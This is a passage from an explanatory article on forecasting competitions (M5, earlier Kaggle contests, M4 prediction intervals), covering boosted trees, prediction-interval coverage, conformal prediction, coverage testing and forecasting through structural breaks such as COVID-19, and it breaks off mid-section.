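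*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams entered. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, alongside an M5 Uncertainty contest for quantile forecasts. For three months, teams could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day and see how each scored on 28 days of hidden sales. The organisers then released those sales, and the teams forecast the next 28 days without feedback, the only period that counted towards the final result.

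The organisers scored forecasts with a version of the scaled error that squares the misses, because many products sell nothing on most days. If a product sells 5 units on four days out of ten and none on the other six, a forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 2.0, while a forecast of the true average, 2 units, has an error of 2.4. Absolute error would favour the forecast of zero, which would leave the shelf empty. Squared error favours the true average, with a mean of 6 compared with 10 for the forecast of zero. The organisers weighted each series by its dollar sales and counted all twelve levels equally, so the single series for total sales mattered as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

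### One model for all products

Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods. Most of these used LightGBM, an open-source program for building gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the day is a Saturday, and gives every case in a group the same prediction. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

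The training table has a row for each product, store and day. Its columns hold what a forecaster would have known at the time, such as average sales in recent weeks, the day of the week, the price as a percentage of its usual level, any special event, and labels for the product and store. Suppose the model starts from average sales over all rows, which are 2 units. The first tree might add 3 units for products that sold more than 4 a day last month. The second might add 1.5 when the price is at least 10% below its usual level, and the third might add 0.5 on Saturdays. A product that meets all three conditions would then get a forecast of 2 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7 units. Real models use hundreds of trees, each with several tests and smaller corrections.

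Pooling the products helps most with events that are rare in any one series. Suppose a brand of soup has had two price cuts in five years, and an estimate of how its sales respond, based only on those two cuts, is typically off by 40 percentage points. If responses differ between products by only about 10 points, the average response across thousands of products will be off by about 10 points for the soup. If responses differed by 60 points, the soup's own history would be the better guide. Boosted trees can also do something between pooling all the products and treating each one separately, by splitting them into groups that respond differently.

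Pooling may work even when the series are unrelated. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) cites a theoretical argument for this by Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman.

But pooling alone did little to improve accuracy in M5. The organisers ran two machine-learning benchmarks, both with a separate model for each series and with a single model pooling all the series. Pooling reduced the neural network's error from 0.977 to 0.961 but raised the random forest's from 1.010 to 1.065. All four versions did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, whose error was 0.847. They used recent sales but no price or calendar data, so the leading teams' success must have depended on their inputs and on how they built their models.

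Boosted trees made that work easier. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) say they had expected neural networks to do better, based on their experience at Amazon. They point out that LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, handles missing values, frequent zeros and inputs on different scales, and has good default settings. One team finished 59th with very little work on its inputs. Neural networks could compete (a combination of 43 of them came third), but they needed more skilled tuning.

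The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate at a South Korean university who had little forecasting experience. Im trained two versions of a LightGBM model for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store, 220 models in all. One version forecast a day at a time and used each forecast as an input for the next day. The other left out the most recent sales, so that it could forecast all 28 days directly. In Im's tests on past data, the day-by-day version was more accurate on average but less stable, so Im forecast each series with a plain average of six models, three of each version.

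### Where the 22% came from

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks automatically chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the higher levels. It scored 0.671 and the winner scored 0.520, a reduction of about 22%. The gain varied enormously between levels:

| Level | Number of series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction in error |
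|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department within a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all twelve levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

Random variation probably explains much of this pattern. If a product sells one unit a day on average and customers arrive independently, its daily sales have a standard deviation of about 1. A method that forecasts 5% too low has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.05² = 1.0025, so correcting the bias barely reduces the error. For the total sales of 30,000 such products, the standard deviation is √30,000, or about 173 units, but the 5% bias amounts to 1,500 units. A better model of holidays or weekly patterns therefore makes forecasts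 of the total much more accurate but barely improves forecasts for a single product.

Part of the gain also came from information that the exponential smoothing benchmark didn't have. The organisers tested another version of exponential smoothing, which forecast total sales and then divided them among the products. When they gave it the number of states allowing SNAP purchases on each date and whether there was a special event, its error on total sales fell by 25%, but there was no useful improvement for individual products.

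A retailer should look at the row of the table that matches its decision. A 31% gain on store sales could matter a great deal for staffing, but someone ordering soup for one store would see a gain closer to 3%.

### Why so few teams beat exponential smoothing

Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, while 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and fewer than half beat the naive forecast. The winner's 22% improvement on the benchmark was unusual even among those 415 teams. Only five improved on it by more than 20%, and 166 improved on it by 5% or less.

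The 7.5% success rate exaggerates the difficulty for a serious team, because most teams submitted only once and 2,939 submitted nothing in the final month. But even if all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that submitted in that month, the success rate for that group would have been only 16%.

Accuracy depended on more than the choice of algorithm. *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) notes that the same machine-learning algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some entries and lost to them in others. It lists more than a dozen other choices involved, including how to prepare the inputs, which series to pool and how to test the model. Teams also had trouble recognising their best forecasts. Of the 672 teams with a submission that beat the benchmark, 257 selected one that didn't.

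### The return on complexity

Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, thought the organisers had made too little of the fact that only 7.5% of teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), he provocatively suggests treating that figure as a rough prior probability that a new method will beat simple exponential smoothing. He also reports that the winner was more accurate than the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, and that the benchmark beat all of the top five on 19.3%. He advises comparing any expensive system with a simple benchmark that costs a fraction as much.

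Kolassa doubts that better forecasts for single products save much money either. Suppose a shop will sell 3 units this week, has none in stock and can only order packs of 8. A forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6, but both lead to an order of one pack. Of 929 products at a European retailer, only 18% came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12.

The organisers emphasised the top 50 teams, which all beat the benchmark by more than 14%, and Makridakis and colleagues concluded that machine learning had entered the mainstream of retail forecasting. They expected substantial benefits for retailers, citing research that small gains in accuracy can considerably reduce inventories. Kolassa replied that these studies don't apply to restocking a supermarket. One used a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales, and another dealt with aircraft spare parts. But a more recent comparison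 of retail methods, *A systematic benchmarking pipeline for demand forecasting*, found that small differences in error and bias can meaningfully change the costs of holding stock and running out. Whether small gains in accuracy help a retailer probably depends on pack sizes and delivery schedules, which M5 did not include.

In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) accept that simple methods fitted to one series at a time may still be competitive on the most detailed data.

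Kolassa also argued that Walmart is an unusually easy case for exponential smoothing, because it keeps prices steady and runs few promotions. If so, complex methods should improve on exponential smoothing by more at other retailers. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2022) found only minor differences between Walmart's sales series and those of two other grocers. This doesn't settle the question, because similar series can still differ in how much a promotion calendar would help to predict them.

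### Six earlier competitions on Kaggle

Kaggle had hosted similar contests for years, and academic forecasters had mostly ignored them. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviewed six of them. The table shows how much lower the errors of the first- and fiftieth-place entries were than those of the naive or seasonal naive forecast, whichever was better.

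| Competition | Series | Winning approach | 1st place | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart department sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Statistical methods | 27% | 11% |
| Walmart sales in storms, 2015 | 255 | Statistical methods | 30% | 25% |
| Rossmann store sales, 2015 | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 74% | 71% |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | about 145,000 | Neural networks | 27% | 18% |
| Favorita grocery sales, 2018 | about 210,000 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 60% | 59% |
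| Restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 27% | 25% |

These gains look larger than the 22% in M5 partly because the baselines are weaker. The M5 winner's error was 39% below the seasonal naive forecast's, and exponential smoothing alone achieved slightly more than half that improvement. Bojer and Meldgaard left out exponential smoothing because it can't handle missing data, so their table doesn't show how much machine learning improved on it.

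The 2014 Walmart contest had thousands of related series, yet statistical methods won. The winner used all the stores to estimate each department's seasonal pattern, then forecast each series separately with methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The third-placed entry was 4% worse, although it did little more than average the nearest weeks of the previous year, after lining up the holidays and adjusting for growth. Fuel prices, unemployment and temperature barely improved the forecasts. Boosted trees might do better on the same data today, because the software has improved since 2014.

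Promotions and holidays were much more informative at Rossmann, a chain of drugstores. The winner used decision trees with inputs such as the number of days until the next promotion, and beat a hybrid of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and boosted trees by 11%. The Wikipedia contest had no useful outside information, but its 145,000 series provided enough data for neural networks to take six of the top eight places. Machine learning had a small advantage in the contest covering 821 restaurants, where a Kalman filter, an older statistical method that updates its estimates with each observation, finished 33rd, 2.4% behind the winner.

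### When complex methods earned their advantage

Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that machine learning does better on detailed data with many zeros or with relevant outside information. That information has to be available in advance, as planned prices, holidays and restaurant reservations are. Weather added little, even when entrants had the actual weather instead of a forecast. A very large collection of series can partly make up for a lack of outside information, as the Wikipedia contest showed. M4, with 100,000 mostly unrelated series and no outside information, produced a gain of nearly 10% over its main baseline.

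Quick feedback and shared work also helped. Kaggle entrants could test an idea on the leaderboard within hours, and in M5 they published about 650 scripts for others to build on. Favorita entrants borrowed methods from the earlier Rossmann and Wikipedia contests. A firm with one analyst and a new system lacks most of this, though it can imitate the leaderboard by testing its methods repeatedly on past months.

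The training data must also cover the products the firm needs to forecast. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) withheld a fifth of the products from training on several retail data sets, then forecast them from their recent sales. LightGBM's scaled error rose by as much as 0.311, and in the worst case it forecast only two thirds of actual sales. When they removed the product label from the inputs, the error rose by at most 0.061. The label probably lets the model learn patterns specific to each product, which don't help with products missing from the training data. For products in the training data, the average of the forecasts from LightGBM and a neural network that tracks each product's state had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons.

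### What a winner's score means for everyone else

The best of thousands of entries has usually benefited from some luck. Suppose 1,000 methods all have a true average error of 0.60, but their scores in any one month vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest score would average about 0.50, an apparent improvement of 16%, but the same method would be expected to score about 0.60 the following month. M5 entrants shared algorithms, inputs and code, so their scores did not vary independently, and luck must have had a smaller effect than in this example.

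It was still large enough to affect the ranking. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) ran the winner's code on the final 28 days and the four 28-day periods before them. They compared it with a simpler alternative, a single LightGBM model that forecast sales for the 70 departments within stores and divided each forecast among the products according to their recent sales.

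| Test period | Winner's method | Department-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| 4 (public leaderboard) | 0.634 | 0.576 |
| 5 (final ranking) | 0.518 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.563 |

The department-level model did better in four of the five periods, but its score in the final period would have put it around 35th. Ma and Fildes built it after the outcomes were public, so these results don't prove it is the better method, but they do support their description of the final rankings as "somewhat of a lottery".

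The instability came from the higher levels. Correlated errors don't cancel when forecasts are added or averaged. Training on individual products ignores these correlations, so the total can be far off when many forecasts are too high or too low on the same day. Across the five periods, Im's method scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on single products and between 0.20 and 0.54 on total sales.

This also helps explain why so many teams selected the wrong submission. When Ma and Fildes trained one model on all products, the day-by-day version's error on total sales rose from 0.213 in the leaderboard period to 0.537 in the final one, while the direct version's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. A team that trusted the leaderboard would have dropped the direct version, which did better in the final period. Im's average of both versions was a sensible protection against this, though it couldn't guarantee first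 place.

Kolassa adds that Kaggle's format rewards risky forecasts, since entrants lose nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th. A retailer that has to restock every week would prefer a steadier method.

A typical user should therefore expect a smaller gain than the winner's 22%, and may see none without careful testing. Boosted trees succeeded in several contests covering different companies and years, which is better evidence than any one team's score, and Kolassa agrees that luck alone can't explain their success. A retailer with similar data could reasonably test them against exponential smoothing, over several past months and at the level where it makes decisions.

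## How often outcomes fell inside the stated prediction intervals

A shop needs to know how far sales might rise above the forecast to decide how much extra stock to keep. According to the 2020 review by Makridakis and colleagues, neither M1 nor M3 scored how well forecasters estimated this uncertainty, and forecasters made little use of the Winkler score for prediction intervals between 1972, when Winkler proposed it, and M4. The coverage figures for M1 and M3 come from researchers who later computed intervals for the same series and counted how many outcomes fell inside.

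### Coverage on the M1 and M3 data

Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, measured how often values fell outside the prediction intervals for the 1,001 series of M1. Within the data used to fit the models, the share outside was close to the theoretical share. It was much higher among the later values that the models had to forecast, for most series, methods and forecast horizons (how far ahead the forecasts were made). A developer who checks intervals only against the fitting data will therefore probably find nothing wrong with them.

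Prediction intervals remained too narrow even with better software. When Makridakis and colleagues applied modern automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA to the M1 and M3 data, the 95% intervals covered as few as 76.8% of outcomes and never more than 95%. At 76.8%, outcomes fall outside the interval more than four times as often as they should. ARIMA's coverage was particularly poor, although its point forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of exponential smoothing. FFORMA, the runner-up in M4, averaged 94.5% coverage on the same data.

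### Three causes of narrow intervals

The review gives three reasons why standard intervals are too narrow. Probably the most important is that the software calculates them as if the chosen model were correct. Suppose two models fit a product's past sales equally well. A flat model forecasts 100 units and a rising one forecasts 115, both with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5. If the program picks the flat model, its 95% interval is 100 ± 1.96 × 5, or 90.2 to 109.8. This interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome if the flat model is right, but only a 15% chance if the rising model is right. If both models are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is 55%.

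Even when the model is correct, the forecaster must estimate its parameters, and most time series software leaves the error in those estimates out of its intervals. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to 12 months of sales, the noise had a variance of 100, and the error in the fitted line six months ahead added 100.8. A 95% interval based only on the noise is ±19.6. The total error has a standard deviation of √200.8, or 14.2, so the interval covers only 83% of outcomes. With 48 months of data, the line's error variance falls to 11.5 and coverage rises to 94%. This cause matters most for short series, which were common in M1 and M3.

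The third cause is the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, which gives the multiplier of 1.96. Real errors often include a few very large ones, for example when a strike closes a factory. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 10 in nineteen months out of twenty and 50 in the other month. A 12-month history has a 54% chance of containing no such month. The forecaster would then estimate a standard deviation of about 10, and the 95% interval would cover 92% of outcomes, a fairly small shortfall. But the 99% interval would cover only 96%, so it would miss four times as often as stated.

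Overfitting also helps explain the 1987 result, because it makes a model's errors on past data smaller than its errors on future data. Coverage gets even worse if the pattern in the data changes, as it did for many series during the pandemic.

### How the M4 entries did

M4 scored both point forecasts and 95% prediction intervals. Its scaled interval score divides the Winkler score by the average past error of the seasonal naive forecast. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives results for the five best-ranked sets of intervals on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which made up 95% of the contest. The coverage gap is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between actual coverage and 95%. Lower values are better in every column.

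| Entry | Gap, yearly | Gap, quarterly | Gap, monthly | Gap, all three | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl (winner) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| FFORMA | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Doornik and colleagues | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 14.6 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing (organisers' baseline) | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 16.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

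The coverage of Smyl's intervals was within half a percentage point of 95% for all three kinds of series, and FFORMA's was within two points. *The M4 Competition* states that, to its organisers' knowledge, no earlier methods had estimated uncertainty so precisely. These results are stronger evidence than FFORMA's 94.5% coverage on the older data, because the M4 outcomes were hidden from the forecasters.

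Exponential smoothing's 95% intervals contained 83.9% of yearly outcomes, and those from Fiorucci and Louzada's method contained 78.6%. These figures are inferred from the gaps between actual and stated coverage. Both gaps were above 5 points, and coverage can't exceed 100%, so the intervals must have contained too few outcomes. Both methods came much closer to 95% on monthly series. Yearly series provide less data to estimate from, and each step ahead is a whole year, which gives trends more time to change. Only three entries beat the exponential smoothing baseline on the interval score, even though its yearly intervals missed about three times as often as stated.

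The third-placed team set the widths of its intervals by withholding the end of each series and testing the intervals on it (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2020, *Card forecasts for M4*). The team found that standard intervals for yearly data were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead, so average coverage could be acceptable even though the intervals were wrong at both horizons.

The standard formula assumes that a proportion $\rho$ of each year's deviation carries over to the next. The error variance therefore grows with the horizon as $1+\rho^2+\rho^4+\dots$, with one term for each year ahead. Doornik and colleagues instead made the standard deviation grow as $1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the standard interval for the sixth year is 1.9 times as wide as for the first, while theirs is 4.7 times as wide. They then multiplied the widths for each type of series by the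 constant that gave the best interval score on the withheld data.

Doornik and colleagues submitted 90% intervals, even though M4 scored them as 95% intervals, because the narrower intervals had scored slightly better on the withheld yearly data. They discovered after submitting that this was not true of the other types of series. Their overall gap of 4.4 points from 95% probably means a coverage of 90.6%, almost exactly the 90% they were aiming for.

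### Why combining intervals helps

Disagreement between methods is useful for judging uncertainty, but an interval from a single model doesn't account for it. The flat and rising models above can be combined in several ways. The table uses the same assumption as before, that each model has an even chance of being right.

| How the interval is set | 95% interval | Width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
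| Flat model alone | 90.2 to 109.8 | 19.6 | 55% |
| Average of the two models' endpoints | 97.7 to 117.3 | 19.6 | 68% |
| Average of the two models' probabilities | 91.8 to 123.2 | 31.4 | 95% |
| Widest range of the two intervals | 90.2 to 124.8 | 34.6 | 97.5% |

Averaging the endpoints gives an interval with a better centre but no extra width. Averaging the probabilities gives each possible outcome the mean of the probabilities that the models assign to it, so the forecast spreads out when the models disagree. This works perfectly here because the example assumes that exactly one model is right, but it makes the intervals too wide if every model's intervals are already wide enough. Taylor and Meng describe this increase in spread as a significant problem. Averaging endpoints, which are quantiles, gives a sharper forecast. A third option, which they credit to Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and their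 co-authors, is trimming, which controls the spread by leaving out some of the forecasts.

freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) demonstrates software that takes the widest range of two models' intervals. This is a crude correction, but it makes sense if the separate intervals are known to be too narrow. *Combining interval forecasts* compares several simple rules with a plain average, using both simulations and forecasts by professionals. The best rule depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how strongly their forecasts were related. A user should therefore check the coverage of the individual methods before choosing how to combine them.

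Averaging endpoints guarantees an interval score no worse than the mean of the individual methods' scores, whatever the outcome. If one method's 95% interval is 80 to 110, another's is 100 to 130 and the outcome is 125, their interval scores are 630 and 30, with a mean of 330. The averaged interval, 90 to 120, scores 230.

Averaging the intervals of several methods can still give a worse result than using the best method alone. When Wang and colleagues averaged the intervals of eight standard methods on the M4 data, the result scored 16.2, which was better than seven of the eight, but exponential smoothing alone scored a better 15.0. They then used features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality, to predict which methods would give good intervals for it, and dropped the others or gave them less weight. This improved the score to 14.3, although the coverage gap was 4.8 points, slightly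 worse than the 4.0 for exponential smoothing. They warn that they had access to the M4 outcomes, which the entrants did not.

Weights probably mattered for FFORMA's intervals too, though accounts differ on how the intervals were combined. Wang and colleagues describe a plain average of intervals from the naive, seasonal naive and Theta methods. Makridakis and colleagues, who include one of FFORMA's developers, describe a combination with weights designed to give the right coverage without too much width. The yearly scores, where lower is better, fit the second description better. The naive and seasonal naive methods are identical on yearly series and scored 56.6, Theta scored 44.5, and FFORMA scored 27.5. A plain average of such poor intervals would be unlikely to do so well.

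Simpler combinations also did well in M4. *A simple combination of univariate models* describes an entry that took the median of four models' intervals and finished sixth for interval accuracy.

### Quantile forecasts in M5

A single 95% interval doesn't show how far outcomes might go beyond it. In the M5 Uncertainty contest, teams forecast nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 Walmart series. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) lists the levels as 0.005, 0.025, 0.165, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. These give a median and central intervals of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. Almost 900 teams competed, according to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), and many of the best used gradient boosting. Boosted trees can forecast a quantile when trained to minimize pinball loss instead of squared error.

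Coverage is hard to interpret for products that sell in very small numbers. Suppose a product sells 0.5 units a day on average and customers arrive independently. It sells nothing on 61% of days and at most one unit on 91%. The correct 0.25 quantile is 0 and the correct 0.75 quantile is 1, so a perfect "50%" interval contains 91% of outcomes. High coverage for such products is not evidence that the forecaster was too cautious.

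An average score over all nine quantiles is also a poor measure of accuracy at the extremes. For normally distributed outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct 0.995 quantile is 2.58. If a team states 2.00 instead and makes the matching mistake at the lower end, its 99% interval misses 4.6% of outcomes instead of 1%, but its average pinball loss rises by only about 0.5%. A team could therefore rank highly with 99% intervals that miss more than four times as often as they should. *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the forecasts separately by quantile and by level of aggregation, which is a better way to look for such failures.

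Extreme quantiles are especially hard to forecast for total sales. Suppose a forecaster adds up 30,490 product forecasts whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 175. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, it is about 3,050. In that case, assuming the errors are independent would make the interval for the total about one-seventeenth as wide as it should be.

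The contest's final test had only 28 days of total sales, too few to show whether a team's 99% intervals covered 99% of outcomes. Even if days are independent, a "99%" interval that actually covers 95% of outcomes has a 24% chance of containing all 28. A retailer that needs to prepare for a one-in-two-hundred day would have to test the forecasts over several years.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a method's own past forecast errors, so it doesn't need a correct model or normally distributed errors. The basic version has four steps:

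1. Fit the forecasting method to the older data, leaving out a later set of $n$ cases.
2. Forecast those cases and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k=\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new forecast to get a 95% interval.

With 39 withheld cases, $k$ is 0.95 × 40 = 38, so the second-largest error sets the width. If that error is 17 units and the new forecast is 200, the interval runs from 183 to 217. With 19 cases, the forecaster has to use the largest error. With fewer than 19, no finite width guarantees 95% coverage.

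The guarantee depends only on ranking. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 40 positions when we rank it with the other 39. It has a 38/40 chance of being among the 38 smallest, and in that case the outcome falls inside the interval. In general, if there are no ties,

$$0.95\le P(\text{outcome inside the interval})<0.95+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With this approach, a poor forecasting method still gets valid intervals, but they will be wide. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) applies it to averages of several models and allows for the models being wrong. Software can also apply it to almost any method. Scalecast's *Confidence Intervals* documentation describes a simple version that uses percentiles of the errors on withheld data. It warns that the intervals can overfit those data, so it tests them on another set of outcomes.

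The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over many possible sets of withheld cases, and any one set may contain unusually small errors. With 39 cases, there is about a 9% chance that the intervals will cover less than 90% of future outcomes. The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. If the same width applies to a stable product and a volatile one, the intervals may cover 99% of outcomes for the first and 91% for the second. Dividing each error by the recent variability of its series before sorting reduces this difference in coverage.

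The ranking argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Time series often break this condition. If errors had a standard deviation of 10 in the withheld period and have 15 now, an interval of ±19.6 covers only 81% of outcomes. The newest error tends to be larger than the others, so it is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking. For the same reason, forecasters can't use errors from forecasts one month ahead to set the width of intervals six months ahead.

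Adaptive versions keep changing the width as outcomes arrive. In one simple form, the forecaster starts with a half-width $w_1$ and updates it after each outcome:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,(m_t-0.05)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. If $\eta$ is 20, each miss widens the interval by 19 units on each side, and each success narrows it by 1. The width can stay steady only if there is about one miss for every 19 successes, which is 95% coverage. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

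$$\text{share of misses}-0.05=\frac{w_{T+1}-w_1}{\eta T}$$

If the errors are bounded, the width is too, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Coverage therefore approaches 95% in the long run, even if the data aren't exchangeable and the pattern keeps changing.

But this is only an average over time. Suppose the half-width is 20 when errors suddenly jump to about 70. The forecaster misses three times in a row while the half-width rises to 39, 58 and then 77. If errors later return to normal, it takes 57 successes to bring the half-width back to 20. The intervals are too narrow just after the change, when a warning would be most useful, and too wide for a long time afterwards. A larger $\eta$ speeds up the response but makes the width fluctuate more when errors are stable.

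### Checking coverage with 20 or 50 forecasts

A user can test a supplier's intervals by recording them in advance and counting the misses. The same test works for intervals that a language model states. If forecasts are independent and each has a probability $p$ of missing, the chance of at least $c$ misses in $n$ forecasts is

$$P(X\ge c)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose the user wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting intervals that really cover 95% of outcomes. With 20 forecasts, such intervals produce three or more misses 7.5% of the time and four or more 1.6% of the time, so the threshold for rejecting them is four misses. If the true coverage is 80%, the chances of zero, one, two and three misses are 1.2%, 5.8%, 13.7% and 20.5%, which add up to 41% and leave a 59% chance of detecting the problem. With 50 forecasts, the threshold is six misses.

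| Resolved forecasts | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejecting if coverage is 95% | If coverage is 90% | If coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% | 95% |

Twenty forecasts are therefore too few to rely on, because intervals that miss four times as often as stated would pass the test about two times in five. Fifty forecasts are enough to detect an error that large, but usually not enough to detect a true coverage of 90%, at which the intervals miss twice as often as stated. With 200 forecasts, the test would detect this smaller error about 86% of the time.

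The threshold should depend on how harmful it would be to reject good intervals or accept bad ones. Someone who can easily switch suppliers might reject the intervals after three misses in 20. This raises the chance of detecting 80% coverage from 59% to 79%, but brings a 7.5% chance of rejecting good intervals. Having no misses in 20 forecasts is evidence against 80% coverage, which would produce that result only 1.2% of the time, but weaker evidence against 90% coverage, which would produce it 12% of the time. The user should also check the widths, since very wide intervals will pass any test that only counts misses.

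All these figures assume independent forecasts. Suppose instead that the 50 forecasts cover five related products on ten dates, and that on each date the five intervals either all contain their outcomes or all miss them. The user then has only ten independent tests. The threshold becomes three dates with misses out of ten, and the chance of detecting that coverage is only 80% falls from 95% to 32%. Forecasts spread over many dates are therefore much more useful for this test than the same number made in one week.

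## Live forecasts when the pattern broke: epidemics and electricity demand

A supplier's intervals can pass a test on fifty forecasts and fail the following month, because the test covers only the conditions on those fifty dates. Sometimes there is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as when a government closes offices or a new variant of a virus spreads faster than the last one. This is called a regime change, or structural break.

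### Why a correct model keeps missing after a shift

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks are the main cause of severe forecasting failures in economics, and that shifts in a series' average level are the most damaging. A model that leaves out a relevant variable is less accurate, but while conditions are stable it forecasts about as well as its fit to past data suggested. If the average shifts, its forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

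Suppose daily demand for a product averages 100 units, and half of any departure from the average carries over to the next day. A forecaster has found exactly this model. Then the average moves to 140. The first equation below gives the new demand, where $e_t$ is random noise, and the second gives the forecast:

$$y_t=140+0.5\,(y_{t-1}-140)+e_t,\qquad f_t=100+0.5\,(y_{t-1}-100)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives an expected error of (1 − 0.5) × (140 − 100) = 20, whatever the last value was. The naive forecast recovers because it has no average to return to.

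| Days after the shift | Expected demand | Model's expected forecast | Model's expected error | Naive forecast's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 135 | 115 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 137.5 | 117.5 | 20 | 2.5 |

The model's forecasts rise because yesterday's demand is one of its inputs, but they level off at 120 while demand levels off at 140. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the model's 95% intervals then contain only 48% of outcomes. Re-estimating the average helps only slowly. With 200 old values and 10 new ones, the estimate moves from 100 to about 102.

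The naive forecast is less accurate before the shift, with a mean squared error of 133 against the model's 100. Another remedy is to keep the model and add its latest error to the next forecast. This removes the bias from the second day but adds the previous day's noise, so the mean squared error is 200 both before and after the shift. After the shift, that is much better than the uncorrected model's 500. Castle and colleagues compare such devices to insurance, because the forecaster accepts a little extra error all the time to avoid a long run of misses. They also note that exponential smoothing is relatively robust to shifts in level, which may be one more reason for its good record in the M competitions. Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* (2022) summarises later work in which Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry also recommend robust devices for forecasting through pandemics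 and climate change.

None of these methods does anything about the first day. The model and the naive forecast both miss by 20.

### COVID-19 deaths

In an epidemic the growth rate often changes, and the resulting forecast errors compound. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week after several weeks of 30% growth. If that growth continues, it will have about 2,860 cases in four weeks. If cases instead start falling by 20% a week, it will have about 410. In that case, a forecast that extends the trend is seven times too high, while a naive forecast of 1,000 is less than two and a half times too high.

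The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested how well forecasters coped with such a break in the pattern. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020. Each week, teams submitted forecasts for the weeks ahead in a common format, and the hub archived them before the outcomes occurred. It had collected more than 92 million predictions by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and method. Some simulated how infection spreads through a population, while others used statistical models to extend recent trends.

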